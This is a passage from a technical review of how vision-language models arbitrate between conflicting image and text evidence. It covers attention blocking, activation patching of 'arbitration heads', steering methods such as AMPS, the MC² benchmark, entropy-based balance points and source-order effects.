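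Gupta and colleagues confirmed that this peak matters by blocking attention. Without blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly in 64.9 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell to 33.4 per cent when they blocked the current token's attention to the image at that step, and to 15.0 per cent when they also blocked all other tokens after the image. Blocking during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy. The blocked model often guessed "apple" or "banana", which are sometimes right, so the remaining 15 per cent doesn't measure leftover visual information.

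When a model gives a short answer, it may have extracted what it will use from the image before it writes anything. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting. Blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image didn't reduce accuracy for direct answers, provided the question tokens could still attend to the image, but it did for step-by-step answers. That loss was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64. Text that stated the colours needed for the count removed the loss. As with leave-one-out, zero loss doesn't show that the image is unused.

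Raising attention helps only when it is selective. In another of Gupta and colleagues' tasks, a caption contradicts a photo about where objects are, and the model must report both versions. Without a boost to attention, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got both right in 21.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 49.8 per cent when they boosted attention to the image for the photo's version and to the text for the caption's. When they boosted attention to the image throughout, it fell to 8.6 per cent. The boost was large, with an effective factor of about 11, enough to raise a share of attention from 0.05 to 0.55.

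Kang and colleagues moved attention from sinks to other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that already focused on the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, rose from 31.1 to 33.7. When they did it in all heads, the model could not generate responses and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests directly whether part of a model affects the answer, by copying that part's activation from one run into another. Pan and colleagues, in *Beyond Modality Preference*, use it to find the heads that decide between image and text on conflict inputs. The procedure for one head and one input is:

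1. Run the model on image, text and question together, and record the margin Δ = log *p*(image's answer) − log *p*(text's answer).
2. Run it on the image and question alone, and save the head's output at the last position of the prompt. Do the same with the text and question.
3. Repeat the conflicting run, but replace the head's output with the one from the image-only run. The increase in Δ is the image effect, *C*_V.
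4. Do this again with the output from the text-only run. The decrease in Δ is the text effect, *C*_T.

For the umbrella input, where "red" has a probability of 0.60 and "blue" 0.35, Δ is 0.54. If the image-only output raises it to 0.94 and the text-only output lowers it to 0.24, the head's effects are 0.40 and 0.30. Pan and colleagues set negative effects to zero, keep the smaller of the two, and average over the calibration inputs:

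head score = average of min(max(*C*_V, 0), max(*C*_T, 0))

This head gets 0.30 for the umbrella input. A head with effects of 0.90 and −0.10 gets zero, because it pushes toward "red" whichever run its output comes from. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) guards against such heads by instead making each answer correct equally often.

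Pan and colleagues used only 10 calibration inputs, all from MC², a set of 2,000 image-text conflicts. For 1,000 heads, this still takes about 20,000 patched runs, but they only need to be done once per model. The high-scoring heads were in similar places with as few as three inputs. Pan and colleagues selected the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads and called them arbitration heads.

### Steering through 30 heads

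Pan and colleagues steer the model by changing attention in these heads instead of adding a steering vector. Before the softmax, they add an offset to the attention scores of tokens from the desired modality and subtract it from the attention scores of tokens from the other modality. The offset is 30 for the top-scoring head and proportionally smaller for lower-scoring heads.

Because softmax is exponential, an offset of 30 multiplies the attention ratio between an image token and a text token by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. Even a head with a tenth of the top score changes the ratio by a factor of about 400. The strongest heads receive almost nothing from the other modality, but the remaining heads can still receive information from it.

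The table shows results on MC² in per cent. "Alone" is the model's accuracy when given only that modality, which indicates how much steering could reasonably achieve.

| Model | Follows image: before / steered to image | Image alone | Follows text: before / steered to text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.25 / 79.50 | 85.40 | 42.20 / 86.75 | 87.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.70 / 59.80 | 84.35 | 55.25 / 80.60 | 87.30 |
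| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.45 / 60.95 | 86.80 | 54.55 / 84.50 | 87.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.10 / 51.70 | 82.50 | 56.75 / 86.00 | 85.80 |

Steering toward the text works almost as well as removing the image, but steering toward the image is less complete, especially in InternVL3-8B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, telling the model which modality to follow gave 61.10 per cent for the image and 64.60 per cent for the text. Zhang and colleagues' steering vector gave 59.95 and 61.05 per cent, though Pan and colleagues ran it at a quarter of its standard strength to keep the answers stable.

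Intervening on the same heads also worked on three other sets of conflicts. On CorrelationQA, where a misleading picture accompanies a textual description, Qwen3-VL-8B's image-following rate rose from 20.11 to 46.88 per cent and its text-following rate from 51.19 to 58.86 per cent. The intervention added about 0.04 seconds to a request that otherwise took 0.23 seconds.

Pan and colleagues also changed other sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to check that the selection matters.

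| Heads changed | Follows image when steered to image | Follows text when steered to text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| 30 at random | 47.50 | 44.55 |
| 30 at random from the same layers | 54.75 | 50.55 |
| 30 with the lowest scores | 47.20 | 42.40 |
| all | 77.10 | 86.70 |
| 30 with the highest scores | 79.50 | 86.75 |

The layer-matched control, the most informative one, produced less than a quarter of the full effect in either direction, so the effect depends heavily on which heads are chosen within a layer.

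The lowest-score control may not have tested anything. A head scores exactly zero if, on each of the 10 inputs, at least one of its effects is zero or negative. If the signs were random, about 56 heads in 1,000 would score zero, more than enough to fill a set of 30. The published formula makes a head's offset proportional to its score, so the offset would be zero for all of these heads. The control's results fit this, since they differ from the results without intervention by at most five answers in 2,000.

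Pan and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify which modality to trust, and that giving the model only that modality could then be a strong alternative. Their tests don't include partial conflicts, where a correct answer needs some evidence from each modality. It is also unclear whether the heads transfer to very different domains.

### What patching can establish

Unlike removal and gradients, patching identifies the parts of the model that let one modality dominate when both are present, because it changes only one component and keeps the inputs the same.

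Patching shows that a head's output can shift the answer, not that the model needs that head. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested need separately by setting head outputs to zero. They showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object was or what colour it usually is. Patching identified 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads as influential. Disabling the main group changed 68 to 96 per cent of the correct answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of those about the visible colour.

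Pan and colleagues' results also show that attention share can miss changes in the content a head reads. In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, the influential heads' attention to the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average when the question was about the visible colour. In PaliGemma, equally important heads had nearly the same image attention for both questions, and the content they read changed instead. Steering by attention offsets might therefore work less well in PaliGemma, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

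Influence over the answer can also be uneven. Vankadaru and DuTell studied conflicts between an image and what a model expects to see. Their "arbitration heads" are the 20 heads whose output most directly favours the image's answer, and are not chosen by patching. In seven of eight architectures, disabling these heads reversed 4 to 25 per cent of the answers that had followed the image. Tripling the heads' deviation from their average output reversed 12 to 33 per cent of the answers that had followed expectation, so most of those answers stayed wrong.

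Patching single heads at the last position, as Pan and colleagues do, can miss contributions that are spread out. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patches every position because visual information is distributed over hundreds of image tokens. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* found only weak effects for single heads in the vision encoder, but patching whole layers showed that the encoder matters more than those effects suggest. Other heads can also compensate when one is changed, so the effects of changing heads one at a time may not add up to the effect of changing them together.

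The method has two further limits for measuring contribution on a single input. It needs two known candidate answers to define the margin, and its head scores are averages over inputs, so they describe the model rather than any one input. An engineer could avoid both limits by patching the 30 heads together on one input, with the model's own image-only and text-only answers as the candidates. This would take five runs and no labels, but it would give no result when the two answers agree.

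## How the balance between image and text changes from input to input

When an input's image and text disagree, the model's answer shows which one it followed, so this test needs no access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues' MC² dataset contains 250 such inputs for each of eight kinds of question. On this dataset, the same model can follow the image on most questions of one kind and the text on most questions of another.

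### How MC² works

Each input starts with a photo and a question from TDIUC, an older collection of visual questions. A language model writes a short passage that fits the scene but supports a different answer. For a photo of a cake shaped like a fire truck, the passage describes a cake that looks like a police car. Inputs are kept only if weak vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, can answer the question from the photo alone and also from the passage alone. Three people check that the two answers differ.

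The screening helps avoid mistaking a model's failure to read a photo for a preference for text, but it doesn't rule out this mistake on every question within a task. For example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answers only 84.4 per cent of the counting questions correctly from the photo.

The model answers each two-option question twice, with the options swapped the second time. Zhang and colleagues count it as following the image only if it picks the image's answer both times. This removes any bias toward the first option. It probably also sets aside inputs on which image and text have nearly equal influence, since the order of the options can most easily change the answer there. On sport questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B followed neither source consistently in 32 per cent of cases.

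The table gives following rates in per cent, image first and text second, when the prompt doesn't mention which source to use.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 35 / 52 | 42 / 31 | 78 / 14 | 89 / 8 | 78 / 13 |
| Sport | 20 / 60 | 32 / 36 | 66 / 13 | 94 / 4 | 94 / 3 |
| Colour | 11 / 82 | 30 / 38 | 71 / 20 | 84 / 10 | 35 / 36 |
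| Position | 9 / 75 | 25 / 56 | 46 / 38 | 74 / 19 | 22 / 59 |
| Attribute | 8 / 88 | 22 / 55 | 45 / 46 | 59 / 27 | 36 / 48 |
| Activity | 10 / 79 | 12 / 71 | 42 / 44 | 74 / 21 | 71 / 20 |
| Counting | 1 / 96 | 2 / 86 | 52 / 40 | 64 / 29 | 19 / 59 |
| Sentiment | 2 / 86 | 3 / 94 | 18 / 69 | 50 / 41 | 60 / 28 |
| Average | 12 / 77 | 21 / 59 | 52 / 35 | 73 / 20 | 52 / 33 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same average, yet they differ by more than 40 points on sentiment. With 250 inputs per task, the sampling error is about three points, so most of these differences are real. The balance varies by task in every column. Qwen2.5-VL-7B follows the image on 78 per cent of object questions and 18 per cent of sentiment questions, so a slight overall preference for the image describes it poorly.

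Part of the variation may come from how plausible an answer the passage offers compared with the photo. In one published example, the photo shows cows running, the passage describes three sheep eating grass, and the question asks what the cows are doing. A model may answer "running" simply because the passage is about sheep. Questions about sentiment can favor the text instead, because a passage can state that someone is bored while a facial expression is ambiguous.

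In the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, larger models follow the image more. Of the inputs on which a model followed either the image or the text, the share on which it followed the image rises from 41 per cent in InternVL3-9B to 82 per cent in InternVL3-78B, and from 60 to 79 per cent between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The LLaVA models stay at 30 per cent or below at every size. All of these models are well behind the current best, so the table shows how much the balance can vary, but not what it is in today's systems.

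Instructions also change the balance. With no instruction, InternVL3-14B followed the image on 45.8 per cent of inputs and the text on 37.5 per cent. It followed the image on 88.2 per cent when told to use the image, and still on 24.0 per cent when told to use the text. The instruction to use the image had much less effect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, which followed the image on 7.2 per cent of inputs without it and 16.0 per cent with it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues print identical figures under the two opposite instructions, presumably by mistake.

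### One model, one benchmark, three results

Three groups have run Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MC² without steering, and they disagree about which modality it prefers.

| Source of the figures | Follows image | Follows text | Image's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 52.2 | 35.4 | 60 |
| Huang and colleagues | 42.0 | 57.6 | 42 |
| *Beyond Modality Preference* | 32.7 | 55.3 | 37 |

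The same model's accuracy from the photo alone is 99.3 per cent in the first source and 84.4 per cent in the third, so the prompts or the scoring must differ. Small differences in method can move a following rate near 50 per cent from one side of that mark to the other. They matter much less for a model that strongly favours the image or the text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image's share is 13 per cent in the first source and 15 per cent in the second.

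### Relative uncertainty

*When Modalities Conflict* attributes much of the variation between inputs to how sure the model is of each source. The measure needs two extra runs, one with the question and the image and one with the question and the text. The Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities in each run measures how unsure the model is. With *H*ᵗ for the text-only run and *H*ᵛ for the image-only run, the relative uncertainty is

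Δ*H* = 2(*H*ᵗ − *H*ᵛ) / (*H*ᵗ + *H*ᵛ)

Δ*H* ranges from −2, when the model's answer is uncertain only for the image, to 2, when it is uncertain only for the text. For the umbrella input, if "anything else" counts as a single answer, the entropies are 0.19 for the caption and 0.22 for the photo, so Δ*H* is −0.16. The model's answer is slightly more certain for the caption, but it still answers "red".

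To vary Δ*H* widely, the experimenters drew coloured shapes and controlled the difficulty of the image and the text separately. The easiest image has one large shape on a white background. In the hardest, the target fills about 5 per cent of the picture and sits among 70 other shapes, most of which overlap it. The text may state that the triangle is blue, say that it has the colour of a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue, or compare its colour to something the model has to know, such as the wings of a morpho butterfly. Entropy rose with the intended difficulty. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average image entropy rose from about 0.25 at the easiest level to over 1.5 at the hardest.

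In all six LLaVA and Qwen models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as Δ*H* rose, and the same pattern appeared on four of the MC² tasks. Almost any system that weighs two sources will rely less on one as its uncertainty about that source grows. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent, which the paper calls the *balance point*, is more informative. A model with no preference for either source would cross at zero. The Qwen models crossed below zero, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it half the time. The LLaVA models crossed near zero or above.

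Comparing models by balance point can reverse a ranking based on following rates. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL on the coloured shapes, but its balance point was closer to zero. Qwen2-VL was better at reading these images, so the image was the easier source more often. Qwen2.5-VL followed the image even when the text was much easier.

The model's provisional answer also changes more often from layer to layer when an input is near the balance point. The experimenters used the logit lens to read off this answer at every layer, and counted how often it switched between the image's answer and the text's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when Δ*H* was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times otherwise. Switches were rare when the text described some other shape and so didn't really conflict with the image, at 0.35 per input in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

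### Why the balance point moves

The paper treats the balance point as a stable property of the model, yet reports that it varies significantly between datasets and lies closer to zero when both sources are hard. The formula itself could produce such shifts. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the image alone puts one ahead by *a* logits while the text alone puts the other ahead by *b*. Suppose the model also has a fixed leaning of 1 logit toward the image, so that it is undecided when *b* = *a* + 1. The following figures are an original calculation.

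| Lead from the image, *a* | Lead from the text, *b* | *H*ᵛ | *H*ᵗ | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.19 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.77 |

The leaning is the same in every row, but dividing by the total entropy moves the balance point toward zero as the sources become less certain, which is the shift reported in the paper. The division also magnifies trivial differences on easy inputs. Entropies of 0.001 and 0.01 give a Δ*H* of −1.64, although the model is practically certain of both answers, while 0.5 and 1.0 give only −0.67. MC² consists mostly of easy inputs, so a balance point measured there isn't directly comparable with one from the coloured shapes. Expressing the leaning in logits would make the comparison fairer.

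*Beyond Fixed Biases* (2026), a later version of the same work, reports that the downward curve also holds for other measures of uncertainty. It also reports that fine-tuning a model to follow a chosen modality generalised when the training inputs were near the balance point, but not when one source clearly dominated. Training near the balance point also reduced the switching between layers.

### Blurring the photograph

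In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan and colleagues blurred the photos in three steps and left the text unchanged. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on each version, with and without the conflicting passage. All figures are percentages.

| | Original | Slight blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the image alone | 85.40 | 84.10 | 77.35 | 65.10 |
| Follows image in conflict | 47.25 | 40.00 | 14.10 | 3.20 |
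| Follows text in conflict | 42.20 | 49.25 | 73.95 | 84.65 |

The slight blur lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but it lowered how often the model followed the image by 7 points, enough to turn a small preference for the image into one for the text. Under the strong blur, the model still answered most questions correctly from the photo, but it almost never followed the photo when the text contradicted it.

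The accuracy of 65 per cent may overstate how often the model could read the answer from the blurred photos. If the questions kept their two options, a model could score 65 per cent by reading the answer from only 30 per cent of the photos and guessing on the rest, because half the guesses would be right. That 30 per cent is still far more than 3 per cent.

Blur affects accuracy and following so differently because accuracy is measured with the photo alone, while following is measured when a passage supports the other answer. Suppose the blur reduces the photo's lead for its answer from 4 logits to 1, and the passage gives the other answer a lead of 3 logits. With the photo alone, the probability of the photo's answer falls from 0.98 to 0.73. In a conflict, if the two leads simply offset each other, it falls from 0.73 to 0.12.

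An input's balance can therefore change a great deal without any visible loss of ability. Testing only whether the model can read the image, as the screening for MC² does, will not detect this change. For the same reason, two photos a person would call equally clear could fall on opposite sides of the balance point.

### Which source comes first

The order of the sources can matter as much as their quality. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models on passages that contradict the answers the models give without them. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept only those that the model answered the same way every time. The images are pictures of typed passages, so image and text can carry exactly the same words.

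Lee and colleagues compared how often a model followed a single passage when it was given as an image and when it was given as text. A model counted as following the passage only if all three of its replies gave the passage's answer. Their score is the image's following rate minus the text's, divided by the sum of the two and multiplied by 100, so 100 means the model followed only the image and −100 means it followed only the text. Most scores were slightly positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, at 43 on the ConflictQA dataset, while both LLaVA models scored below zero.

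They then gave each model two passages, one as an image and one as text, that contradicted each other and the model's memory. They tested both orders. On ConflictQA, 8 of the 13 models favored the image in one order and the text in the other. On NQ-Swap, a dataset in which the passages differ only in the name that answers the question, 6 models did.

In Lee and colleagues' figures, the model favoured whichever source came later in 12 of the 14 reversals. The preferred modality is therefore more regular than they suggest by calling it "essentially arbitrary". The average of a model's scores for the two orders roughly measures its leaning toward the image, and half the difference between them measures its leaning toward the later source. The last two columns below show these measures, calculated from the published ConflictQA scores.

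| Model | Image first | Text first | Leaning toward the image | Leaning toward the later source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 | 82 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 | 33 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | 74 | 2 | 71 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 | −17 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −84 | −2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-1.6-34B have strong, opposite preferences between image and text, and the order of the two hardly matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has almost no preference between the modalities here but strongly prefers the later passage. On NQ-Swap, however, the same model scores 33 with the image first and 30 with the text first, so it moderately prefers the image and has no preference for the later source. Lee and colleagues suggest that models rely more on modality when the passages differ more in content, as they do on ConflictQA, where a language model wrote each passage from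 scratch.

MC² swaps the order of the answer options but not of the image and passage, and in its printed examples the image always comes first. With the image first, 9 of the 10 open models in the ConflictQA experiment favoured the text. Some of the text preference that Zhang and colleagues found in most models on MC² could therefore be a preference for whichever source is closest to the question. Running MC² again with the passage first would show how much of it is due to order.

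Lee and colleagues also tried to make models treat the two forms alike, using prompting, steering, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Most of these attempts were ineffective, and only supervised fine-tuning had moderate success. Steering can still change which modality a model follows, as Zhang and colleagues' vector and Pan and colleagues' attention offsets do, but that is a different aim from making the model indifferent to the form of its evidence. If a model favours whichever source comes later, a fixed push toward the image could make it less consistent on half of its inputs.

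### Is there a stable leaning?

The order experiment seems to contradict the balance-point account. In the experiment, preference changes with the prompt layout and the dataset, whereas according to the balance-point account, each model has an inherent leaning once uncertainty is factored in.

Differences between datasets don't establish whether the balance point moves. Passages in one dataset may be easier to read as text and those in another as images, which would change how often the model follows each modality even if the balance point stayed the same. Reversing the order of the two sources is a much better test. The entropies *H*ᵗ and *H*ᵛ come from runs with only one source, so they don't depend on the order. If reversing it changes which modality the model follows, relative uncertainty can't be the reason, and the balance point must have moved. The balance point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on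 ConflictQA must have moved by a large amount.

So the balance point can't be a property of the model alone. It could still be stable for a given order and type of material, and the LLaVA models suggest that it sometimes is, since they favour text in both orders and on both datasets. One way to find out would be to collect answers in both orders, measure the two entropies for each input, and fit

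log-odds of following the text = *β*₀ − *β*₁ (*H*ᵗ − *H*ᵛ) + *β*₂ *o*

with *o* = 1 when the text comes last and −1 when the image does. If *β*₀ is similar across datasets for the same model, the model has a leaning in the sense that *When Modalities Conflict* intends, and *β*₂ is a separate habit. If *β*₀ changes sign from one dataset to the next, the leaning belongs to the set-up. Results from typed passages would also need repeating with photographs, because reading a passage from a picture and recognising a scene may not give the image the same standing.

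### The image against what the model already knows

An image can also conflict with the model's prior knowledge, even when no text in the prompt contradicts the image. *Visual context sensitivity* is the extent to which a model follows the image rather than its prior knowledge in such cases. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can rely on prior knowledge when told to use the image, and on the image when told to use prior knowledge. Told to consider only the image, a model shown a horse with the wrong number of legs still answers "4". The same model answers that a watermelon's rind is usually red when it is shown one with a red rind and told to ignore the image.

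The first failure could mean that the model never encoded the extra or missing leg. Li and colleagues tested this by training a decoder to redraw the picture from the last layer's activations at the image positions. They trained it only on ordinary pictures, so it could not have learned what a five-legged animal looks like. The activations came from three models that scored near zero on questions about such animals. People counted the altered number of legs in 93 to 98 per cent of the redrawn pictures.

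The information had therefore survived in the language model, but it is less certain that the model could have used it. The decoder was trained to extract the information, which may still be in a form that the model can't use at the answer position. The watermelon case is stronger evidence that the problem is how the model uses the image, because poor vision would not make it follow the image against an instruction.

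Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models to obey instructions to use or ignore the image, and used patching to find the layers where the two kinds of run diverge. These were a narrow band in each of the six models, at depths that depended on the architecture. From the last of these layers they learned a single direction *u*, of length 1, and set the activation's component along it to a constant *c*:

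*h* ← *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

One value of *c* makes the model follow the image and another makes it follow its memory. The direction improved control even in models that had not been fine-tuned, and without any instruction in the prompt. Adding a steering vector shifts every input by the same amount, whereas this formula moves every input to the same value, *c*, along the direction, so an input already near *c* hardly changes.

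Control was far more reliable when the contradicting fact came as a sentence than when it came as an image, and the gap grew with model size. Similarly, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) report in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that models tend to accept new information about something named in text, but fall back on memory when the thing appears in an image. Their explanation is that recognising something in an image takes more layers, so the new information arrives too late to suppress the usual recall of facts. Step-by-step reasoning didn't close this gap.

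This can be reconciled with the slight advantage that Lee and colleagues found for passages in image form, because their images spell out the name and the new fact in words, so the model only has to recognise letters. If the explanation from Paraselli and colleagues is right, the advantage should disappear when a photograph replaces the name.

### The contribution ratio beside the answers

The results above concern which source the answer follows. Huang and colleagues also computed the modality contribution ratio, their noise-and-gradient measure, on MC² under two prompts, one telling the model to answer from the image and one telling it to follow the text. The table shows each model's average image ratio over the eight tasks, with the lowest and highest task values in brackets, and the percentage of inputs on which the unsteered model followed the image.

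| Model | Image ratio, told to use the image | Image ratio, told to use the text | Follows image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.50 (0.44–0.55) | 0.49 (0.46–0.52) | 14.2 (0.4–33.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.37 (0.32–0.42) | 0.33 (0.18–0.39) | 12.7 (2.0–28.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.39 (0.33–0.41) | 0.35 (0.29–0.38) | 33.6 (6.8–64.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 (0.42–0.53) | 0.46 (0.40–0.50) | 42.0 (8.8–72.4) |

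LLaVA-1.5-7B stands out because image and text contribute equally by this measure, yet the model follows the image in only 14.2 per cent of conflicts. The two results don't come from matching runs, since the ratios were measured with a preference prompt and Huang and colleagues don't state which prompt they used. But a difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues got 11.9 per cent without a preference instruction, and they describe this model as poor at following such instructions, so a prompt to prefer the image would be unlikely to raise the figure to 50 per cent.

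A photo can contribute a good deal to an output even when the answer follows the text, so the mismatch doesn't mean the ratio is wrong. The ratio also has no sign, so evidence against the answer counts as much as evidence for it.

The ratio can't be used as a substitute for preference, because following rates vary enormously across tasks while the ratios hardly change. Under the image prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B follows the image on 0.4 per cent of inputs for sentiment questions, with an image ratio of 0.50, and on 33.2 per cent for object questions, with a ratio of 0.49. Ranking the eight tasks by ratio and by following rate, for each model and prompt, gives eight rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.46, none of which differs reliably from zero with only eight tasks.

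Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the measure reliably indicates preference, because the image's ratio is higher on average when the prompt favours the image. This average difference appears in all four models, but it is only 0.01 to 0.04. On individual tasks, the ratio is higher under the image prompt in 20 of the 32 comparisons, lower in 8 and equal in 4. On position questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ratio is 0.42 when the model is told to use the image and 0.50 when it is told to use the text, which is the opposite of the expected direction and a larger difference than any of the averages. By comparison, the same kind of instruction changed InternVL3-14B's image-following rate from 24 to 88 per cent.

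Comparing models doesn't help much either. The LLaVA and Qwen models received different levels of noise, so only models in the same family can be compared. The larger Qwen model has a higher ratio than the smaller one and follows the image more often. In the LLaVA family, the smaller model has the higher ratio. It follows the image 1.5 points more often than the larger model in these figures, but 2.5 points less often in those of Zhang and colleagues.

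Task averages could hide a connection that exists between individual inputs. A direct test would split one model's conflict inputs by the modality the answer followed, then compare the two groups' ratios under the same prompt and order of sources. This would require more than three draws of noise per input. Any difference between the groups would also need to hold within each task, because otherwise it might only reflect that one group has more questions about sport and the other more about feelings.

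## Setting steering strength from the contribution ratio

The contribution ratio could help to predict how an input will react to steering, even if it is a poor guide to which source an answer follows. No single steering strength suits every input, so Huang and colleagues use the ratio to adjust the strength for each input in AMPS (Adaptive Modality Preference Steering). Qwen2.5-VL-7B follows the image on 42 per cent of conflict inputs without steering, 54 per cent with unadjusted steering and 73 per cent with adjusted steering. It is unclear whether the ratio produces the gain from adjustment, because the published formula also doubles the average strength.

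### A test on 100 inputs

Huang and colleagues began with 100 inputs on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured either the text or the image. They steered the model toward the other modality, using a vector with the same direction for every input, and raised the strength in steps. Moderate strengths changed the model's preference. Beyond a threshold, the output quickly became nonsensical, repetitive or empty.

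They then grouped the inputs by contribution score and plotted the effect of steering for each group. They conclude that inputs differ systematically in how much steering they tolerate, and add that inputs with high conflict between image and text break more easily. Their evidence is the plotted curves, and the accompanying text doesn't give failure rates or define high conflict.

The threshold is well supported, because Zhang and colleagues found the same collapse on 2,000 inputs. The difference between groups is much less well supported. With 50 inputs in each group, a difference between failure rates of 20 and 40 per cent would have a standard error of about 9 points, so only large differences could be distinguished from chance. The grouped comparison also covers only steering toward the text, whereas AMPS has its largest gains when steering toward the image.

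Another problem is that the groups may be based on the raw score rather than the ratio, as the plot's label suggests. The raw score depends heavily on the model's confidence, and confident answers take stronger steering to change. The groups could therefore respond differently to steering because of confidence, regardless of how much the image contributed.

### Learning to Steer

AMPS extends a method by Parekh and colleagues, who compute a separate steering vector for each input. They add a desired and an undesired continuation to the prompt and take the difference between the resulting activations. The desired continuation depends on the input. If an image contains a request for help with hacking a bank account, the continuation treats the activity as harmful. If the question is about savings, the continuation recommends a financial adviser. Someone has to know the appropriate behaviour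 to write the pair, so the method can't handle an incoming request directly.

Parekh and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small network to predict the vector from the model's activation at the last token of the plain request. They multiply the network's output by the steering strength and add the result to the activation of every generated token at one layer. The network has two layers, with 100 hidden units between them. Once the activations were available, training took 10 to 20 seconds for the safety task and about a minute for a task on invented objects.

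The safety test used a fifth of 1,531 requests in which an otherwise harmless question refers to a sensitive activity named in the image. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. The unsafe score is the share of replies that a safety classifier rates as unsafe, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upward. The last column covers legal, financial and health questions only.

| Steering vector | Unsafe score | Share of replies that refer to an expert |
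|---|---|---|
| none | 0.276 | 0.250 |
| random direction, same length | 0.183 | 0.224 |
| average over all inputs | 0.161 | 0.329 |
| average, harmful-activity prompts only | 0.089 | 0.276 |
| predicted by the network | 0.082 | 0.395 |
| computed with the right prompts | 0.094 | 0.382 |

The network is the only practical option that does well in both columns. The shares in the last column are all multiples of 1/76, which implies 76 test questions, so the network leads the plain average by only five replies. On Qwen2-VL it leads by 14 replies, 45 against 31, which is more convincing. The random direction reduced unsafe replies by almost half as much as the network did, although it carries no information about safety. When a steering result is reported without such a control, much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

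Replies got noticeably worse at a steering strength of 3 for every kind of vector. Parekh and colleagues used 2.2 for the network on LLaVA-1.5. A strength of 1 worked best for questions about whether an object is in the picture.

In another experiment, which comes close to what AMPS requires, they trained the network on a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, with a vector of zeros as the target for the safe ones. On safe test requests, 87.4 per cent of the replies were identical to the unsteered ones, compared with 5.2 per cent under the average vector. Such a network can therefore learn how strongly to steer as well as in which direction, at least when the target is all or nothing and the inputs are as easy to tell apart as safe and unsafe requests. AMPS requires the network to learn much finer differences in strength.

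### The scaling rule

Huang and colleagues prepare the network as follows:

1. For each training input, run the model once with an instruction to answer from the visual context and once with an instruction to answer from the text context. Subtract the activations at one layer to get *h*ᵛ − *h*ᵗ, which points toward the image.
2. Measure the image's contribution ratio *r* by adding noise to the cache and taking gradients.
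3. Average *r* over all inputs of the same task, such as counting or colour. This average is the anchor *r̄*.
4. Compute *γ* = 1 + *β*(*r* − *r̄*)/*r̄*, where *β* determines how much the ratio matters.
5. Multiply the difference from step 1 by 1 + *γ*.
6. Train the network to predict this scaled vector from the activation the input produces without either instruction.

During use, the network reads the activation *h* and the intervention is

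*h* ← *h* + *αg*(*h*)

where *g*(*h*) is the predicted vector and *α* the overall strength. Nobody measures a ratio for an incoming request, so the ratio can affect the answer only through what the network learned from it. This makes AMPS fast. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a steered request took 0.40 seconds and an unsteered one 0.39, and memory use rose by 0.3 per cent.

The anchor prevents the rule from accounting for differences between tasks. Without steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B follows the image on 72.4 per cent of object questions and 8.8 per cent of sentiment questions. Yet both tasks get the same average multiplier, because deviations from a task's own average cancel out. Huang and colleagues justify the anchor by noting that models don't fail completely on whole tasks, but a model that follows the image on only 8.8 per cent of a task's inputs is close to failing completely.

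They steer at layer 14 in all four models, following Parekh and colleagues, who chose that layer to reduce invented objects in LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the difference between the two instructions is largest and most consistent at layers 20 to 23, so a later layer might suit this task better. But the layer is the same with and without scaling.

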